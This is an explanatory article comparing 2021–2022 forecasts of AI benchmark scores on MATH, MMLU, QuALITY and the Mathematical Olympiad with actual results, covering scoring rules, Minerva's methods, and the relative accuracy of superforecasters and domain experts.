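# How forecasters underestimated AI benchmark progress in Steinhardt's Hypermind contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

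## The benchmarks, the forecasters and how forecasts are judged

In mid-2021, paid forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind estimated that by the end of June 2022 the best AI system would solve about 13% of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The best score by then was 50.3%.

The forecasters were competing in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had set up to predict progress in AI. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, put similar questions to other participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They also guessed too low. Both contests used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems on which researchers score AI systems, usually by the percentage answered correctly. Participants had to predict the state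 of the art, the highest eligible score that anyone had reported by a given date.

### MATH, MMLU and two harder-to-place tests

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school contests. The problems are sorted into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, and 5,000 are kept for testing. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles a boy could pick if he has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones. Two yellows make one pair and the four colours give six mixed pairs, so the answer is 7. An AI system has to produce the answer itself rather than choose from options, and a program checks it against the correct one, so blind guessing scores close to zero.

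The language models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. A version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored highest, after extra training on mathematics exercises. GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger but did not have that training, scored 5.2%. The researchers extrapolated from the trend in model size that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, more than 10^23 times as many as GPT-3. They called this impractical and concluded that large gains would require new algorithms. Scores fell when they had models write out their working before answering.

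All of this was a fair description of the models of early 2021. But the calculation varied only model size, so it gave no indication of how soon a better method would appear. Readers still drew the more pessimistic conclusion. In *Import AI 240*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2021) put "unbeatable" in the headline and told readers that the field was "a long, long way" from solving MATH. Clark knew the field well, having just co-chaired the AI Index, an annual survey of AI.

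The human scores are less certain than their later fame suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues tested only six university students, who each had an hour to answer 20 problems and had to calculate by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right (40%), and three others got 13, 14 and 15. A veteran of the US national olympiad got 18, as did a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose only mistakes were in arithmetic. With so few problems, a score of 8 out of 20 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true score from about 19% to 64%.

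*Language models surprised us*, a 2023 Planned Obsolescence blog post on the forecasting contests, inferred from these figures that most college-educated adults would get well under half of the problems right. A reader who had downloaded the problems disagreed in the comments, saying that many, perhaps most, looked like plug-and-chug exercises and that the one-hour limit could explain the students' scores. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, had written that straightforward use of school mathematics would not solve most of the problems. Six students are too few to settle how hard the problems are, but the question matters for the forecasts because anyone who relied on MATH's reputation in 2021 may have started out overestimating its difficulty.

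MMLU is the older of the two benchmarks, and much the same team built it. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students found the questions in free online sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing exams. A typical medical question describes a man whose blood calcium is low after a surgeon removed his thyroid and tied off several blood vessels in his neck. The test-taker has to pick which of four vessels, if damaged, would explain the low calcium, which requires knowing which artery feeds the glands that regulate it. Random guessing gives an average score of 25%.

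The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than that. The largest version scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other sets of questions, scored 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues reported 34.5% for crowd workers without special training and put expert level at about 89.8%. No group of experts took the whole test. For the expert figure, the researchers used the 95th-percentile score on each exam where they could find one and made what they called an educated guess for the rest.

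A forecaster in 2021 could see that a bigger model had scored nearly 20 points above chance on MMLU, where smaller ones had scored at chance level, and that there was obvious room for further gains. But on MATH, increasing model size had not helped at all.

The XPT added two tests. The first, QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), consists of multiple-choice questions on articles and stories of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At its launch, the best model scored 55.4% and people scored 93.5%. The second was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly world championship for school students. XPT forecasters predicted the year in which an AI system would win a gold medal there.

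### Who counts as a superforecaster

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament in which six teams put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical events, mostly months to a year ahead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the winning team, whose leaders, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online and pooled their forecasts. Kokotajlo's (2019) blog post of the same name explains that each year the leaders also named the most accurate 2% of volunteers "superforecasters".

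*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the accuracy of the top 2% of forecasters did not slip back toward the average the following year, two years running. That is good evidence of skill, because the accuracy of people who had merely been lucky should have fallen. But besides the talent of the people they selected, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues also credit the victory to training in probability, teamwork and the algorithms that combined the forecasts. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, still holds this view. In a 2026 argument over whether AI models had caught up with its forecasters, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasters in the comparison had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their numbers, although discussion and updating are essential to the method.

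Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about the XPT, notes that superforecasters earned their record mainly on short-range questions in geopolitics and economics. She adds that there is limited evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical fields such as AI, to long horizons, or to events unlike those of the past. A question about next year's score on MATH is short-range, which counts in the superforecasters' favour, but it is also technical, and the answer turned out to be unlike anything in the benchmark's short history.

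The term "superforecaster" causes confusion. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, first used it for skilled participants on the forecasting site Metaculus, then changed the wording after learning that "Superforecaster" is a registered trademark of Good Judgment. Many writers use the term more freely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) calls those same Metaculus professionals "top professional superforecasters". Planned Obsolescence applies the word to the Hypermind participants and defines it as people who consistently outperform experts and the public.

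The XPT had superforecasters in the strict sense. Its organisers recruited them as a separate group, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes as people with a record of accuracy over short time horizons. The term fits Hypermind's participants only loosely. Many of them made money from accurate forecasts, but the questions appear to have been open to anyone who signed up, and a shared prize pool gave each person a reason to keep good arguments private. Steinhardt later warned against treating superforecasters as one uniform population, and thought a comparison between Hypermind's forecasters and Good Judgment's might be worth making.

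The title "superforecaster" can be uninformative, as Eli Lifland's case shows. Lifland published predictions for the Hypermind questions, and Steinhardt called him a superforecaster in his account of the results. Lifland replied that he was not one in the trademarked sense, though he granted that some people now use the term for anyone with a good general record. He has such a record. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, he reports ranking first on the overall leaderboard of INFER, a forecasting site where about 50 professionals competed in the 2021 season. His MATH forecast for 2022 was nonetheless far too low, and he called it "quite poor".

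### Ranges, calibration and scores

Steinhardt asked each forecaster for a probability distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the possible scores, rather than a single number. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 30% today and someone is predicting next year's. Their median might be 40%, meaning they think the result is equally likely to land above or below that score. Their 95th percentile might be 55%, meaning they think the result has a 95% chance of being lower, and their 5th percentile might be 32%. The range from 32% to 55% is then a 90% credible interval, because it leaves a 5% chance at each end. A second forecaster with the same median but an interval from 31% to 80% would be much less certain about how much the score will change in a year.

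Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match what happens. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and nine in ten of that forecaster's 90% intervals contain the result. Good forecasts need calibration, but it is fairly easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

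Scoring rules reward calibration and informativeness together. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

score = ln(p)

Since p is at most 1, the score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Suppose two forecasters both think an event unlikely, giving it 10% and 25%, and it happens. The first scores ln(0.10) = −2.30 and the second ln(0.25) = −1.39, so the second wins by 0.92. If the event had not happened, they would have scored ln(0.90) = −0.11 and ln(0.75) = −0.29, and the first would have won by only 0.18. Over many such events, the 25% forecaster scores better if more than about 17% of them occur.

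The rule is also proper, meaning that honesty pays best. Someone who believes that an event has probability p, and reports q, expects to score

p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). It equals zero only when q = p, which is where the expected score peaks. A forecaster who believes the probability is 25% but reports 10% to seem level-headed has an expected score of −0.65, compared with −0.56 for reporting 25%.

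The other common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lu explains that this rule is also proper. Lower scores are better, and if the event happens, the 10% and 25% forecasters would get 0.81 and 0.56. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity and can never recover.

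For a forecast spread over many possible scores, a judge can divide the scale into ranges and take the logarithm of the probability assigned to the range where the result fell. A narrow distribution scores higher than a wide one if the result falls within it, and much lower if the result falls outside. Neither rule has a natural threshold for a good score. Some questions are harder than others, and Lu cautions that Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. A score is most informative when compared with the scores of other people who answered the same questions.

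A single result outside a forecaster's 90% interval is weak evidence of poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have one result in ten fall outside the interval and one in twenty fall above it. Repeated misses on the same side are stronger evidence. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have a 1 in 400 chance of two results in a row above the 95th percentile, and a 1 in 8,000 chance of three. After three, it is more reasonable to think that the forecaster expects too little progress than to blame bad luck.

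One better language model can raise the records on both MATH and MMLU, so the two scores are not independent. If they always moved together, a miss on both would be as likely as a miss on one, at 1 in 20. Misses in different years are stronger evidence than two in the same summer, although even those share a common trend. The size of a miss also matters. A result just above the 95th percentile and one at four times the median each count as one miss, but the second can be thousands of times less likely under the same forecast, which would give it a much worse logarithmic score.

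## Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind: the 2021 forecasts and the 2022 results

Steinhardt opened his contest in August 2021 and closed it at the end of September. Four of its six questions were about benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 in which an adversary makes small changes to each picture to fool the system. The CIFAR-10 score, known as robust accuracy, is the share of pictures that the system still labels correctly. The other two questions were about computing power, including whether the largest AI experiments would be American or Chinese.

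Participants predicted what the state of the art on each benchmark would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* gives the rules for MMLU. A score counted if it appeared in a published paper or on an AI company's official channel. The model did not have to be public, but its developers could not have trained it specifically on MMLU data.

Each question had a prize pool of $5,000, and 60 to 70 people took part. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants on risks from AI, funded the contest. Its *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* (2021) records a $147,180 contract with Hypermind for forecasts on AI development, which probably covered this contest. Steinhardt guessed that the funding mainly led him to use Hypermind instead of Good Judgment.

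### A forecast that looked too optimistic

When the contest opened, the record on MATH was 6.9%. The Hypermind forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. These forecasts implied that the score would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 each year.

Steinhardt, who had helped create MATH, was surprised by how high these forecasts were. In a blog post that August he called the forecast for 2025 "a big update for me" and said he now expected more AI progress over the next four years than he had before. He said he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved half of the problems and "super-impressed" by one that solved 80%. The crowd's trend implied 80% by about 2028, which he said still seemed wild to him. His own estimate would have been very uncertain, but in a remark quoted by Planned Obsolescence, he doubted that even the top of his range for 2025 would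 have included 50%.

Lifland thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to the crowd, since anyone could enter the contest. He described MATH as extremely challenging and predicted slower progress than the crowd did on both MATH and MMLU. The two people who published their reactions at the time, a creator of the benchmark and a forecaster with a strong record, both thought the crowd was expecting too much progress.

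### The results in June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

The MATH result was almost four times the forecast. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20%. The miss on MMLU was smaller, but the record in 2021 had been just under 50%, so the score still rose more than twice as much as they expected.

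Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving faster than safety. But the gap was only 3.8 points, well within the forecasters' interval, so it is weak evidence for that conclusion. The evidence that forecasters underestimated capabilities is much stronger, and nearly all of it comes from the two language-model benchmarks.

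### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Minerva, a language model from Google, held the MATH record at 50.3%. It was built on PaLM, an earlier Google model with 540 billion parameters, which scored 8.8%. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they raised the score.

The Minerva team began by training PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Such text was already available, but Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) explain in *Minerva* that standard procedures for cleaning up web pages often strip out the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning. The team kept the formulas intact.

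They also showed the model four solved problems before each new one, which led it to write out its solution in steps. One MATH problem asks where a line parallel to y = 4x + 6 crosses the y-axis if it passes through (5, 10). Minerva used the slope of 4 to write y − 10 = 4(x − 5), simplified this to y = 4x − 10, and put in x = 0 to get −10. Writing out the steps had lowered the scores of the 2021 models, probably because they made so many mistakes along the way. With the extra training and the worked steps, the largest Minerva model scored 33.6%, already above the crowd's forecast for 2024.

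The rest of the gain, from 33.6% to 50.3%, came from majority voting. The team had the model solve each problem 64 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and took the most common final answer. This works because wrong attempts usually scatter over many different answers, while correct attempts agree. If 20 of the 64 attempts at the line problem end in −10, and the other 44 are spread over a dozen wrong answers with no more than ten votes each, −10 wins even though more than two thirds of the attempts were wrong.

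Size mattered much less than Hendrycks and colleagues had implied with their figure of 10^35 parameters for a score of 40%. A version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3 has, scored 43.4% with voting. Even the smallest version, with 8 billion, scored 14.1% on single attempts. That was better than PaLM, which is more than sixty times larger, and slightly better than the crowd's forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that progress would have to come from something other than size. That progress came within about 16 months and did not require a new kind of model.

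To test whether Minerva had memorised the answers, Lewkowycz and colleagues took 20 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version had solved and changed the wording or the numbers. It did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. They also checked a sample of its correct answers by hand and estimated that about 8% rested on faulty reasoning. If the same was true of the largest version, excluding those answers would lower its score by about four percentage points, to a level still more than three times the forecast.

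### What if the deadline had been two days earlier?

The Minerva paper came out on 29 June 2022, and Google announced the model on 30 June, the day the forecasts came due. Steinhardt was told the timing was a coincidence.

If Steinhardt had set the deadline at 28 June, the published record on MATH would still have been 6.9%. The forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly six points too high, and people might now cite the contest as an example of forecasters overestimating AI progress. Whether the 2022 MATH forecast was too high or too low therefore depended on when one team at Google finished its paper.

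However, models could already score higher than the published record. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available language model, and it scored 19.1%. Nobody had published that score, so it did not count. If someone had, the forecast would have been more than six points too low even without Minerva, and the record would have been right at the limit of what the crowd thought possible.

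The excuse doesn't apply to MMLU either, because the record on that benchmark came from Chinchilla, a language model that the AI company DeepMind had described in March 2022, three months before the deadline.

The later target dates are a better test of the forecasts, because a coincidence of timing should matter less over several years. The record score on a benchmark cannot go down, so any score achieved before a deadline is a minimum for the record at that deadline.

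| 30 June | MATH forecast made in 2021 | Record on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The 2023 score comes from Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*. A reader commented there that GPT-4 had since reached 84.3% using a tool that runs code, but one of the people who collected MATH's human scores objected that such results should not count, because the students had worked without calculators. The 2025 minimum comes from Metaculus, where Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked what the record would be at the start of 2025. The answer was 94.8%.

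Minerva alone beat the forecasts for 2023 and 2024, and it came within two points of the one for 2025. Even if Steinhardt had set the 2023 deadline eleven months earlier, the forecast would still have been less than half of the true score. The deadline is a good excuse only for the 2022 forecast. A single jump in June 2022 accounts for the first three of the four misses, so they are not separate mistakes. But the record then kept climbing and passed the 2025 forecast at least two years early, which strengthens the case against the forecasters.

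GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU by June 2023. *MMLU*, an online list of results from There's AI For That, shows Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 90.4% on 20 June 2024, just above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for experts. The list covers only 22 models, so 90.4% is best treated as a minimum for the top score in both June 2024 and June 2025. By then, scores were so high that forecasters had little room to underestimate further progress on the test.

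### Pay, the interface and skill

Steinhardt suggested several reasons unrelated to AI that the forecasts might have been bad. One was low pay, which gave participants little incentive to do much research. The $5,000 pool for each benchmark, divided among 60 to 70 people, comes to about $80 each, or $20 for each target date. The average for 2022 was lower because more distant dates had larger prizes. Only $3,000 of the $30,000 in prizes was for 2022, and if Hypermind split it evenly over the six questions, the average participant could expect about $8 for predicting the next year's MATH score.

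Another was the interface. On some questions Hypermind limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, so a forecaster who was very unsure had to appear more confident than they were. Lifland complained about this in 2021, well before the results came in. He said that the limits seemed arbitrary and varied from question to question, that all his forecasts would have had longer tails without them, and that readers should mostly look at his medians. In his notes on MMLU he wrote, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of width.)

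After the results, he estimated how much difference this had made. For MMLU, he thought there was about a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval, and perhaps the crowd's too. For MATH he had not reached the limit. He would have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several distributions, as Metaculus allows, but he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. (Steinhardt had illustrated Lifland's forecast with a chart for the wrong question. Lifland said that the right one was hardly more flattering.)

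The option to combine distributions affects how surprising the MATH result was. A symmetrical bell curve centred on 12.7% would need a standard deviation of about 23 points to put the 50.3% result at its 95th percentile. No sensible forecaster would enter that curve, because it would give nearly a 30% chance to scores below zero. But a forecaster who could combine two distributions might give a 90% chance to a score near 12% and a 10% chance to a breakthrough that could land anywhere between 20% and 80%. The median would hardly move, but 50.3% would be at about the 95th percentile, which would make the result a borderline outlier instead of an extreme one.

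A commenter on Steinhardt's results argued that forecasters in 2021 had reason to allow for a breakthrough on MATH, because researchers had tried so few models and methods on it. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year, nearly the same rise as on MATH. The commenter thought that even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance, but admitted to having worked this out afterwards. One well-chosen example does not show how often such jumps happen. Forecasters in September 2021 also could not have read about all of Minerva's methods, since Lewkowycz and colleagues credit one of them, majority voting, to a 2022 paper, but they could have allowed for a breakthrough without knowing what it would be.

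A limit on width cannot explain why the medians were so low, but the way Hypermind displayed current scores might. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, a contest participant recalled that these scores appeared next to the questions, and guessed that they had pulled the less informed forecasters' predictions down. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

The third defence is that these forecasters were not very good. Steinhardt later partly agreed, writing that in retrospect they "seemed not super good at AI questions", or else had not tried hard enough. But people with better credentials did no better. Lifland's forecast for MATH was lower than the crowd's, and so were Steinhardt's own expectations.

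Steinhardt also had a forecast that avoided all three problems. He had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group chosen for its good track record and interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. That is half of what Hypermind's participants shared for all four dates. The group used Elicit, a tool that let them draw any distribution. Their 75th percentile for 2026 was around 50%, so they gave a higher score only about a one in four chance. Minerva reached that score four years early.

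Steinhardt took this to mean that 50.3% would have been far out in the tail of a Samotsvety forecast for 2022. He is probably right, but the group's forecast for 2026 does not quite prove it. Since the best score can only rise, the group could not consistently have given such a score more than about a 25% chance by 2022, but the actual figure could have been 1% or 15%. Good pay, a flexible tool and a strong track record were not enough to make 50% look likely to Samotsvety even by 2026. Hypermind's pay and interface may explain some of its crowd's error, especially on MMLU, but they cannot explain most of the error on MATH.

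In a comment on *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland gave the MATH result as one reason his median date for the arrival of very advanced AI had moved earlier, to around 2050.

### Would machine-learning researchers have done worse?

Steinhardt argued in July 2022 that the typical machine-learning researcher would have underestimated progress by even more than the Hypermind forecasters did. His main evidence was that he had expected less progress than the forecasters, whose predictions he had publicly called surprisingly high, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even less. He would have said that he expected "somewhat" faster progress than they did, though some of his students said "much" faster. He added that when his group released the MATH benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI models could do.

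Other evidence also suggests that this view was common. When Dyer and Gur-Ari announced Minerva, they wrote that people often believed such problems would require major advances in model design, access to outside tools, or perhaps a deeper change of approach. They had reason to present their result as surprising, but their description fits what Hendrycks and colleagues had written the year before.

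However, Steinhardt had not published a numerical forecast for 2022, and his ranking of himself against his colleagues was an impression. Planned Obsolescence looked for advance predictions by other machine-learning researchers and found none. Steinhardt acknowledged this gap and suggested that researchers who wanted to defend their reputation should register predictions for the following year.

It would also be unfair to compare the Hypermind forecasts with other people's casual remarks, because the Hypermind forecasters had a scoring rule and at least a few dollars at stake to make them think. Steinhardt came to agree, explaining in 2023 that the expert "forecasts" he had had in mind came from informal hallway conversations. He also said that he had become more optimistic about what experts could do with some training and the right incentives.

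## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: superforecasters against domain experts

The Hypermind contest had no separate group of experts, so it could not show whether people who knew AI well would have forecast better under the same conditions. The XPT's organisers gave superforecasters and experts the same questions and offered both groups rewards.

AI benchmarks were only a small part of the tournament. Philip Tetlock's research team mainly wanted to know how likely AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change were to cause a catastrophe this century. In their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they promised to team superforecasters with subject experts and to ask about the next three years, the next ten, and thirty years or more. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon, but the short-range questions would show who was good at predicting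 the near future, and perhaps whose long-range views deserved more trust.

### The participants and the four stages

The tournament had 169 participants, most likely 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, instead gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* mentions 88 forecasts behind one of the superforecasters' estimates, too many for a group of 80.

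After the tournament, 23 AI experts answered a survey, so at least that many took part. But only nine predicted when advanced AI would arrive, and only five answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. If similarly few answered the benchmark questions, one or two well-informed people could have shifted the experts' figures substantially.

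Over four stages, participants entered their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote up the main arguments and revised their numbers until the end of October 2022. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, they gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The organisers rewarded accuracy and offered prizes for written explanations that helped other people forecast better. For questions that would take too long to resolve, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

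One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, often waiting more than a week for feedback, and never getting to know a dozen teammates who were mostly anonymous. In total, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were probably not much like the average machine-learning researcher, whose forecasting ability Steinhardt had doubted.

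### MATH before and after Minerva

Participants typically entered their first forecasts around July 2022, just after Google had published Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was then 55%. Taken literally, this meant they were nearly certain that two more years of research would raise the record by less than five points. More likely, they had not heard of Minerva and were still working from the old record of 6.9%. Steinhardt acknowledged that they might have run out of time but thought the forecast still showed poor intuitions about how fast scores could rise.

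By October the superforecasters had heard the news, and their 95th percentile rose to 90% or slightly more. One participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The AI experts had started higher, but Steinhardt pointed out that they might simply have known about Minerva before making their forecasts. Following the news is part of an expert's job, but knowing about a result is different from predicting it, so the July gap between the groups is poor evidence that the experts were better forecasters.

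The final forecasts allow a fairer comparison because both groups had months to catch up. The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and the superforecasters' median was lower. The experts' 95th percentile was 95%. On MMLU, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was about 90%, so they gave about a 1 in 20 chance that an AI system would clearly pass the estimated human expert level (89.8%) by 2024.

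Some participants may have seen results before they were public, an even bigger advantage than reading the news. One chose not to answer the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Anyone else with early access who answered would have looked like a very good forecaster.

In August 2023, Steinhardt made an interim check of the XPT forecasts. The XPT had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so in place of results he used the latest Metaculus forecasts for 2024, which drew on an extra year of evidence. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the AI experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%. A well-placed 95th percentile would have had about a 5% chance of being exceeded, so both groups seemed to have underestimated the chance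 of high scores, the superforecasters apparently by more.

### The 2025 results

The first results based on actual outcomes came in September 2025, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* By then, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the outcomes on the four AI tests.

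| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

A benchmark score could be any number from 0 to 100, and participants had given only five percentiles. To get a probability for the actual score, the institute must have filled in the rest of each distribution and then chosen which part of it to count. It did not explain in its summary how it did this. If it counted every score at or above the actual one, the superforecasters' 9.3% puts the MATH result at about their 91st percentile, still inside their 90% interval. If it counted only a band of scores around the result, the meaning of the 9.3% depends on the width of the band. With ten equal bands,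 someone who knew nothing about the benchmark would give each band 10%, slightly more than the superforecasters gave the correct one.

The first method fits the other evidence better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 90.4% on MMLU in June 2024 was close to the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so they would have given a score at least that high about a 5% chance, which is close to the institute's figure of 7.2%. If the institute used this method, the three benchmark results were only mildly surprising to the experts, and the QuALITY result was almost exactly what they expected. The comparison between the groups should hold with either method, as long as the institute treated both groups the same way.

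The four ratios multiply to about 65, so if the questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by 65 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress better should then be more than 98% sure that the experts did. But the questions were related, as MATH and MMLU were in Steinhardt's contest. If all four were effectively one question, the ratio would be only about 3 to 1, and that person should be about 74% sure. The right figure is somewhere between the two. The experts were probably better at predicting AI progress, but four related results are not enough to show it beyond reasonable doubt.

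The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. AI systems won gold in 2025 without solving problem 6, which is typically the hardest. The superforecasters had given this outcome only about a 1 in 43 chance. A year later, several systems got a perfect 42 out of 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### A forecast that discussion made worse

Participants also predicted spending on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports median forecasts for 2024 of $35 million from the superforecasters and $60 million from the experts. For 2030, both groups expected only about $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence.

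Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that about a third of the "experts" who answered came from fields other than AI, such as biosecurity or nuclear weapons, and that too few AI experts answered to analyse them separately.

A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post found in the tournament's records that the experts had started with much higher forecasts and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters had raised theirs by less. The two groups moved closer together mainly because the experts revised their forecasts in the wrong direction.

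The teams gave plausible arguments for low spending. They pointed out that the cost of the largest training runs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years, and that Meta and Google were cutting costs. They also noted that language models were running short of training text, and one team predicted that GPT-4 would therefore probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Another cited an estimate that, if the fastest earlier trend continued, a single experiment would cost $200 billion by about 2024, more than the largest companies could pay.

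That is a good argument against extending the fastest trend, but the superforecasters predicted much slower growth. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double only every 8.4 years. Epoch, a research group that extrapolated from past data, expected growth of 34% to 91% a year, or a doubling every one to two and a half years. Some XPT participants argued that rich companies were competing hard to build and sell AI, but their view did not prevail.

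By 2023, Epoch's estimate of the cost of the largest training run was already above the superforecasters' forecast for the end of 2024. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following years* has since settled on $178 million for the first year it covers. One training run had therefore already cost about as much as the top of the range that both groups expected for 2030. The median Metaculus forecasts for later years rise from $379 million to more than $1 billion. Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that the largest run would probably cross $1 billion by 2025.

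Some participants needed current data more than better arguments. On a related question about the price of computing power, Hadshar found that they had used outdated figures and so predicted future prices above those already available.

### Were the experts just optimistic about technology?

Experts had an advantage on AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. The gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, roughly the difference between ranking 50th and 43rd out of 100 people, was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

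But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule worked badly for MATH, where it would have given a forecast of 50.3% for 2024 even if it had started from Minerva's score.

Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. A median helps when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors cancel out. It could help much less on the AI benchmarks, where most errors were in the same direction.

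Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Direct air capture plants removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

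Perhaps the AI experts did better because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and progress in AI was fast. They may be optimistic because people who believe in a technology are more likely to make a career of it. That would not mean the same people were optimistic about everything, since the domain experts on climate questions were climate specialists.

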